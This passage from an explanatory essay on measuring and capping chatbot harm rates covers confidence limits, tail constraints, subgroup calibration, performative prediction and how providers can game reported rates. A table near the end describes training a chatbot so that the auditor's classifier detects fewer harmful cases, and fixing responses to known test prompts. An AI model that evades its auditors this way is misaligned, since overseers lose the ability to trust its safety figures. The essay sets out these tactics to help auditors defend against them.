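2. Train the model under a pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation to stay under the cap.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average cost on the test set.
4. Return the model if this limit is under the cap. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the developer can keep the old model.

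If the developer accepts a 10% error probability, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average harm score exceeds the cap. This assumes that users send the same mix of prompts after deployment and that the sample average is close to normally distributed.

Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it never returned an unsafe model. That is just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error probability is below 10%. They also trained a model with three billion parameters under five caps between 0 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. However, they ran each method only once per cap.

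The guarantee still concerns an average cost, so low costs on some responses can offset high costs on others. One model from Liu and colleagues had an average cost of −0.58 and a spread of 16.70. On 4,000 test prompts, the number that Chittepu and colleagues set aside in the second experiment, its upper 90% confidence limit would be −0.24. It would pass the test with a cap of 0, even if about half of its responses were unsafe. The pessimistic constraint in training would probably reduce the spread, but the final test doesn't limit it.

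A provider using this procedure for a harm rate should also replace the confidence limit. HC-RLHF normally uses Student's t-test, which estimates uncertainty from the variation in the sample. If harm is rare, the sample may contain no harmful responses. The estimated variation and the upper limit are then both zero, and the model passes no matter what the cap is. With a true rate of 0.1% and a sample of 500, this would happen 61% of the time.

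Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It avoids this error but would require about 1.15 million responses for a margin of 0.1 percentage points. With the exact binomial formula, also used in the earlier test on 2,000 users, only 2,302 responses are required for 90% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, provided none of them is harmful.

### The argument that rules for every response are brittle

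Pandit and colleagues defend average constraints by arguing that enforcing safety for every response would require a constraint on the worst possible response, "leading to brittle max-violation optimization". The concern is reasonable, because the response with the highest cost among millions may well be one that the cost model has misjudged, and training would then focus on that error.

But a rule that applies to every response doesn't have to work this way. RePO averages the rectified costs, so a single misjudged response has little influence. The main experiments by Pandit and colleagues compare their method, CS-RLHF, with methods that constrain averages, so they don't test whether RePO is brittle.

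CS-RLHF also uses a rectified penalty, but it takes the average first and rectifies afterwards. For costs of −10 and 5 and a cap of 0, the average is −2.5 and the penalty is zero, whereas RePO's penalty would be 2.5 times its weight. (The costs in CS-RLHF are between 0 and 1, so they can't be negative, but responses far below the cap can still offset responses above it.)

The certificate in the name is a theorem about the average. If rewards range from 0 to R_max and the penalty weight is at least R_max/ε, the best possible model's average exceeds the cap by at most ε. Training may not find that model, and Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed weight without calculating R_max.

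The CS-RLHF results on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, show why the mix of prompts matters. On 120 jailbreaks that the models had not seen in training, CS-RLHF gave 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF gave 98, as scored by CS-RLHF's own cost model. That is a large improvement, but CS-RLHF still failed on 12% of them. If jailbreaks made up one prompt in 1,000, failures at that rate would add only 0.012 percentage points to the average rate of unsafe responses.

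### Limits on the worst tail

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example from robotics. A simulated robot has a cost budget of 25 per episode. It incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. The average is 10, well within the budget, but the average over the worst 10% of episodes is 100. This second average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and a tail constraint caps it.

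For a 0-or-1 harm label, CVaR usually adds nothing to a limit on the average. If 0.1% of responses are harmful, the worst 10% of responses contain all of them, so 1% of that group is harmful. Limiting the harm rate in that group to 1% is then the same as limiting the overall rate to 0.1%. A CVaR constraint becomes useful when the quantity is graded, such as the severity of a response or the probability of harm for each prompt.

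For example, a provider could limit the average probability of harm over the riskiest 1% of prompts to 1%. At most 0.1% of prompts could then have a 10% chance of a harmful response. If the provider only capped the average over all prompts at 0.1%, up to 1% of prompts could have that chance. The provider would still need the average cap, because the tail constraint alone would allow every prompt a 1% chance of a harmful response.

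In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest and compare them rank by rank. Their method, RAD, adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a minimum. The developer chooses how much each rank counts. Equal weights still allow cancellation, because making safe responses even safer can satisfy the requirement. CVaR weights count only the most harmful responses.

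They tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model. The cost model classified 55% of responses as safe before safety training, 93% after Safe RLHF, 92% after RAD with equal weights, and 97% after RAD with CVaR weights. But the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so a developer who compared the two by average cost would have chosen Safe RLHF, which produced more than twice as many unsafe responses. This is better evidence of cancellation than the RePO comparison, where the method with more safe responses also had the lower average cost.

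The improvement came with a drop in helpfulness, as the reward model usually rated the CVaR version below Safe RLHF. The improvement was also much smaller on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, more harmful on 24.9%, and equally harmful on the rest. That difference is well within the variation between training runs. RAD measures improvement relative to the reference model, so it doesn't guarantee any absolute level of safety.

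*Risk-averse* training maximizes the average reward over the worst fraction of responses instead of over all of them (*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, 2026). This discourages very bad responses but sets no cap for an auditor to check.

Whether a developer can control the tail without giving up too much depends on the task. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, and the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these robots also exceeded the budget on average. The average hid the tail most clearly for one algorithm, whose cost averaged 19 over all episodes and 139 over the worst 10%.

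They then tried stronger constraints, including ones that targeted the tail directly. On one navigation task with many hazards, none of the 17 settings brought the tail within the budget. Even when the constraints were so strict that the robots almost stopped making progress, the tail was still at least five times the budget. On two tasks that involved running below a speed limit, several methods, including an ordinary average constraint with a lower cap, controlled the tail without ruining performance.

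Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail control works when the robot can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Unlike the robot, a chatbot can nearly always refuse. A provider could therefore reduce the tail of most harms by refusing risky prompts, but the chatbot's usefulness would depend on how often it can give an answer that is both safe and helpful. Such an answer usually exists for someone in crisis, but refusing may be the only safe response to someone who asks for instructions to hurt another person.

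## Rates by subgroup and changes in who the users are

Limits on the average and on the worst cases don't determine which users are harmed. If auditors report rates by age, country, language or type of request, a provider can correct each group's scores separately. This can change how users in different groups rank relative to each other, which correcting to a single overall rate never does.

### One multiplier for each group

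In the earlier example, the scores of 100,000 users predict 200 cases, but an audit finds 100. Suppose 10,000 of these users are under 18 and have the same mix of scores as the adults. The scores then predict 20 cases among minors and 180 among adults, but the auditors find 30 and 70. Matching both figures takes two multipliers. The multiplier for minors is −0.56, which raises their odds of harm by 76%, and the multiplier for adults is 1.33, which lowers their odds by 74%.

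| Original score | Corrected with one overall rate | Minors, corrected separately | Adults, corrected separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.019% | 0.088% | 0.013% |
| 4% | 1.5% | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 53% | 84% | 44% |

An adult with an original score of 20% would now have 6.2%, lower than the new score of a minor who started at 4%. With a 2% threshold for human review, the provider would send 100 people to reviewers under the single correction and 290 under the separate corrections. The 290 include 190 minors from the middle row, and the model's estimate is 13 cases among those minors.

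Rates are noisier for small groups. If the 30 cases among minors have a standard error of 10, the gap between 20 and 30 could easily be due to chance. A soft constraint that uses each group's own standard error is therefore safer than exact matching. More audit data would help, but measuring ten groups as precisely as the whole population takes about ten times as many labels.

Group rates also matter for constraints on the chatbot's responses. Suppose 0.1% of English responses and 0.3% of Spanish responses are harmful, and 90% of responses are in English. The overall rate is 0.12%, so capping it at 0.12% requires no change. Applying the same cap to each language requires reducing the Spanish rate by 60%.

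### Groups that pass while their intersections fail

When groups overlap, their multipliers add. For example, if there is one audited rate for each age group and one for each language, a Spanish-speaking minor's log-odds shift by the multiplier for minors plus the multiplier for Spanish. No constraint covers Spanish-speaking minors specifically, so their rate can still be wrong.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem using a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, the classifier accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair by race and by gender even though it rejects every Black woman.

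Harm rates can hide the same pattern. Suppose 0.2% of English-speaking minors and 0.2% of Spanish-speaking adults come to harm, nobody else does, and the four combinations are equally common. Minors, adults, English speakers and Spanish speakers then all have a rate of 0.1%. A scorer that gives everyone 0.1% matches all four rates, so every multiplier is zero and the correction leaves its scores unchanged.

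*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up study in which common fairness algorithms often met their constraints on single attributes but substantially violated them for intersections of those attributes.

A provider could try to check every combination of attributes, but 18 yes-or-no attributes already produce 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues show that when the groups are large and simply defined, getting enough data is a smaller obstacle than searching for violations. They prove that finding a group with a bad enough violation is as hard as a learning problem for which no fast method is likely to work in every case.

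The same proof suggests a practical approach, because standard learning algorithms often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. An auditor can train a second model to predict, from users' attributes, where the scorer is too high or too low. If those predictions are also accurate on new users, the auditor has found a group that the scorer gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression in this way to train classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large family of groups, defined by 18 attributes in a crime dataset.

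The check on new users is essential because any imperfect scorer is unfair to the people it got wrong, and an auditor can always define those people as a group afterwards.

### Multicalibration

Even when a group's total is right, its low scorers can have a much higher risk than their scores, just as they can when only the overall rate is matched. Multicalibration rules this out. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a predictor α-multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, in each group, the people scored v have an average risk within α of v. The formal definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group. The groups may overlap, and a developer can define them by any rule a computer can evaluate from the users' data, such as every combination of four attributes.

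The rich collection of groups matters because calibration within one group is a weak requirement. A scorer can meet it by giving every member the group's average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the example of a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. The scores are calibrated for the community but hurt the members who would repay. If a simple rule identifies those members, multicalibration requires the lender to score them correctly.

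Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a basic algorithm:

1. Divide the labelled cases in each group by their current score.
2. For each combination of group and score, compare the score with the actual rate. Square the gap and multiply it by the combination's share of all cases.
3. Take the combination with the largest result and replace its score with the actual rate.
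4. Repeat until the remaining gaps are small enough.

Each replacement lowers the average squared error of the predictions by the amount calculated in step 2, so the algorithm must eventually stop. It needs labels for individual cases, or at least a separate rate for each combination of group and score, so an auditor's single total per group isn't enough. With enough information, the algorithm can reorder users even within a group.

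For rare harms, the tolerance α has to be very small. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a scorer that gives everyone zero would pass unless some listed group had a risk above 1%. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, the number of labelled examples needed grows with 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, compared with 1/ε² for calibration without groups. Reducing the error by a factor of ten then takes about 1,000 times as many examples instead of 100 times. This difference appears only if the number of groups grows as the error shrinks, and 1/ε² still applies for a fixed list of groups.

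Large companies can nevertheless run such corrections at scale. *MCGrad* (2025) reports that Meta uses a multicalibration method on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. On 24 of 27 models in live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard correction that treats all users alike.

### Group guarantees for language models

Fedorova and colleagues applied multicalibration to a predictor of whether a language model's answer is correct. They first calibrated it by topic. Among answers about computer security with a predicted chance of 70–80%, the average prediction was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct, so the predictor seemed well calibrated. But only 50.0% of the answers were correct when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The overestimate for the first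 group and the underestimate for the second nearly cancelled out in the topic's average.

Adding groups based on the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, lowered the squared error by a further 4.5–15.0% on four collections of questions. Extending the method to detect unsafe responses also improved accuracy. The unsafe-response predictor is an individual-level model of harm in the sense used here, so this result is among the most directly relevant evidence for a chatbot provider. The method improves the estimates but doesn't change the responses.

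Limiting what a model may answer has greater drawbacks. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) let small models decline to answer multiple-choice questions when their confidence was low, aiming to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%. One version used a single confidence cutoff. The other used a separate cutoff for each level of difficulty, with a stricter statistical test because it had to meet several guarantees at once.

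| Model | Answered, single cutoff | Errors, single cutoff | Answered, group cutoffs | Errors, group cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

The group cutoffs lowered the first two models' answer rates by 37 and 22 percentage points. Their error rates were far below the permitted 10%, so much of this drop came from cutoffs that were stricter than the limit required. On a harder set of questions, some models answered none of them. Salem and colleagues measured wrong answers, which were much more common than harmful responses usually are. At their level of confidence, with five groups and a harm cap of 0.1%, each group would need 4,603 test responses with no harmful ones.

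*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also notes that stronger group guarantees typically make a system more conservative. How much more conservative may depend on the method. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaced a single factuality threshold with one that depends on features of the input. This improved reliability for subgroups, often with a better balance between reliability and the number of candidate answers the system had to return.

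### Why guarantees stop short of the individual

A provider can't get a useful guarantee by dividing its users until each group contains one person, unless it makes further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains why, and gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. Ranges that are right for 95% of patients overall could still be wrong for every patient under 25. Each patient would prefer a range with a 95% chance of being right for someone with exactly their characteristics.

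Earlier researchers had proved that a method can guarantee this for every possible population only by giving almost everyone ranges of infinite average length. This is because no two patients are exactly alike, so the data contain no outcomes from other patients with exactly the same characteristics. Without such outcomes, the method cannot rule out that a given patient is an exception.

Barber and colleagues then weakened the guarantee to cover only groups that make up at least 10% of patients. But if it has to hold for every possible group that large, the best method is hardly better than giving everyone a 99.5% range, which will usually be much too wide.

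The theorem applies only when the method must work for every possible population and no two people have exactly the same characteristics. It doesn't apply to a list of groups fixed in advance, such as men aged 25 to 35. Barber and colleagues give a method that works for such lists if the groups are simple enough for the amount of data. Guarantees are also possible, at least with large samples, if researchers assume that similar people have similar outcomes.

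The theorem is also about ranges for outcomes, which say little about a rare harm. If 0.1% of users come to harm, predicting "no harm" for everyone is right 99.9% of the time. A provider wants to know each user's probability, and Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a similar limit for that. Suppose every user has the same probability of harm, but the provider may not assume so. Intervals that contain the true probability for 95% of users must then have at least this average width:

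| True probability for everyone | Minimum average width of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 percentage point |
| 10% | 75 percentage points |
| 50% | 95 percentage points |

Data from more users doesn't remove the limit, which follows from the e/s bound. If the average rate is 0.1%, up to 5% of users could have a 2% risk without changing that average, and nothing in the data would identify them. An interval one percentage point wide is ten times the average rate.

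A score of 4% for a particular user therefore depends on an assumption, usually that users with similar conversations have similar risks. The assumption may well be reasonable, but an audit of group rates can't confirm it for that user.

### When the mix of users changes

An overall rate can rise or fall without any change in how the chatbot treats anyone. Suppose group A has a harm rate of 0.10% and group B has a rate of 0.50%, and B's share of users changes from quarter to quarter:

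| Quarter | Share of B | Rate in A | Rate in B | Overall rate | Rate at a fixed 5% share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.120% | 0.120% |
| Second | 15% | 0.10% | 0.50% | 0.160% | 0.120% |
| Third | 3% | 0.11% | 0.55% | 0.123% | 0.132% |

The overall rate rises by about 33% in the second quarter, although neither group is at greater risk than before. In the third quarter, both groups are at greater risk, but the overall rate falls by almost 25%. If the cap were 0.13%, the provider would exceed it in the second quarter and meet it in the third.

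The last column gives standardized rates, which epidemiologists routinely use to compare populations of different ages. These weight each group's rate by a fixed share of users, here 95% and 5%, and correctly show no change followed by a 10% rise. Developers can do the same with simulated users by keeping the mix of groups constant from one test to the next.

The choice of mix matters when the groups' rates move in opposite directions. If A's rate fell from 0.10% to 0.09% and B's rose from 0.50% to 0.60%, the standardized rate would fall from 0.120% to 0.116% with a 5% share of B, but rise from 0.160% to 0.167% with a 15% share. An auditor should therefore fix the mix before seeing the results and publish the group rates as well. The unadjusted rate is still useful because it shows how many people come to harm. More people were harmed in the second quarter, and they needed help whatever the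 cause.

A change in the mix of groups can also make an old multiplier wrong. Suppose the scorer can't tell the groups apart and gives everyone 0.24%. Matching the first quarter's audit lowers every score to 0.12%. In the second quarter, the scores still average 0.12%, but the true rate is 0.16%. Separate multipliers would have given A's users 0.10% and B's users 0.50%, so the average would have risen to 0.16% as the mix changed. In experiments by Salem and colleagues, the single cutoff exceeded the permitted error rate in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups shifted.

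### When predictions change what happens

Separate multipliers also fail if the risk within a group changes, and the provider's own predictions can cause such a change. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an influential economic forecast changes the activity it predicts. Juan Perdomo and others brought the idea into machine learning in 2020 under the name "performative prediction". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a deployed model changes its environment and developers retrain it on data from the changed environment.

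For a chatbot provider, the cycle could work like this. A group of 1,900 users has a 4% risk of self-harm, which human review lowers to 1.6%. The provider reviews everyone with a risk score of 2% or more. At first the scores correctly reflect the 4% risk, so the provider reviews the whole group, and about 30 people harm themselves instead of 76. The next audit finds a rate of 1.6%, and the provider lowers the group's scores to match. The scores are now below the threshold, so the reviews stop and the number of cases returns to 76.

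No single score for this group is correct under the provider's rule. Any score of 2% or more leads to a risk of 1.6%, and any lower score leads to a risk of 4%. *Performative Prediction* mentions a classic result that an accurate forecast exists if outcomes respond continuously to predictions, but here the risk jumps at the threshold. If the provider instead reviewed a random five sixths of the users with a score of exactly 2%, that score would be correct for the group. But 38 people would be harmed, eight more than if the provider reviewed everyone.

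Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but shows that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. The provider would do better to predict what would happen without review. This requires auditors to record who was reviewed and estimate how much harm the reviews prevented, because the raw harm rate already reflects the effect of the reviews.

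Users also respond to the safeguards. In the earlier audit example, a classifier detected 90% of the 0.15% of users who showed signs of suicidal planning. If some users learn to rephrase their messages and the classifier now detects only 60%, a provider that still corrects for the old sensitivity would report a rate of 0.10%, a fall of a third due entirely to rephrasing.

Other users may move to a different service, which lowers one provider's harm rate and raises another's. Meta saw a similar shift with scam advertisements, according to a Reuters investigation published by Carrier Management (2025). After Taiwan required platforms to verify advertisers, fraudulent ads decreased there, but Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. According to an internal document, the harm would move along with the revenue.

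A provider should therefore refit its multipliers after every audit and investigate when one changes sharply. The multiplier alone can't show whether the users, the classifier or the chatbot changed.

### Ways to game a harm rate

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) distinguishes performative prediction from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. A provider under a cap has a reason to lower the reported rate, and it can do that without preventing any harm. Suppose 1,200 of a million conversations are harmful, a rate of 0.12%. Each of these steps brings the reported rate down to 0.08% and leaves all 1,200 harmful conversations in place:

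| Step | Calculation | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the definition so that it excludes 400 of the cases | 800 / 1,000,000 | Apply the old and new definitions to the same conversations |
| Add 500,000 harmless conversations, for example from a new translation feature | 1,200 / 1,500,000 | Publish the number of cases and a separate rate for each product |
| Train the chatbot until the auditor's classifier detects 60% of cases instead of 90% | 800 / 1,000,000 | Have people label a random sample, including conversations the classifier passed |

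(The last row assumes that the classifier raises no false alarms and that the auditor still corrects for a sensitivity of 90%.)

Companies can take all of these steps in good faith. They have good reasons to improve definitions and add features. OpenAI has warned that its future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones. Outsiders can't tell an honest revision from a self-serving one unless the company also recalculates its old figures with the new method.

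Another technique is to clean up the part of the platform that the regulator looks at, as Meta did with scam ads in Japan. According to the documents Reuters reviewed, Meta knew that Japanese regulators searched its public Ad Library to judge how well it was tackling scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted what looked fraudulent. They called what they were managing "prevalence perception". One memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. Japan did not introduce the verification rules that Meta feared, and Meta added the tactic to a global playbook.

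Meta told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the deleted ads also disappeared from its platforms. It added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. The deletions did remove real scams, but if the regulators' searches covered 5% of all scam ads, deleting those ads would remove everything the regulators found and only 5% of the total. In December 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had broken EU law by failing to properly assess and reduce the risk from scam ads, as Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission*. Meta can still respond.

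A chatbot provider could do the same by fixing the responses to an auditor's known test prompts. Auditors can prevent this by drawing a random sample from the provider's complete logs after the period has ended, so the provider can't know in advance which conversations the auditors will read.

A cap on the overall rate also gives a provider a reason to remove its most vulnerable users. In the first quarter of the example with groups A and B, closing every account in group B would lower the harm rate from 0.12% to 0.10%. Standardization can't correct for this, because a group with no users has no rate. Auditors would have to ask how many people the provider turned away. Those people may be in just as much danger on another service.
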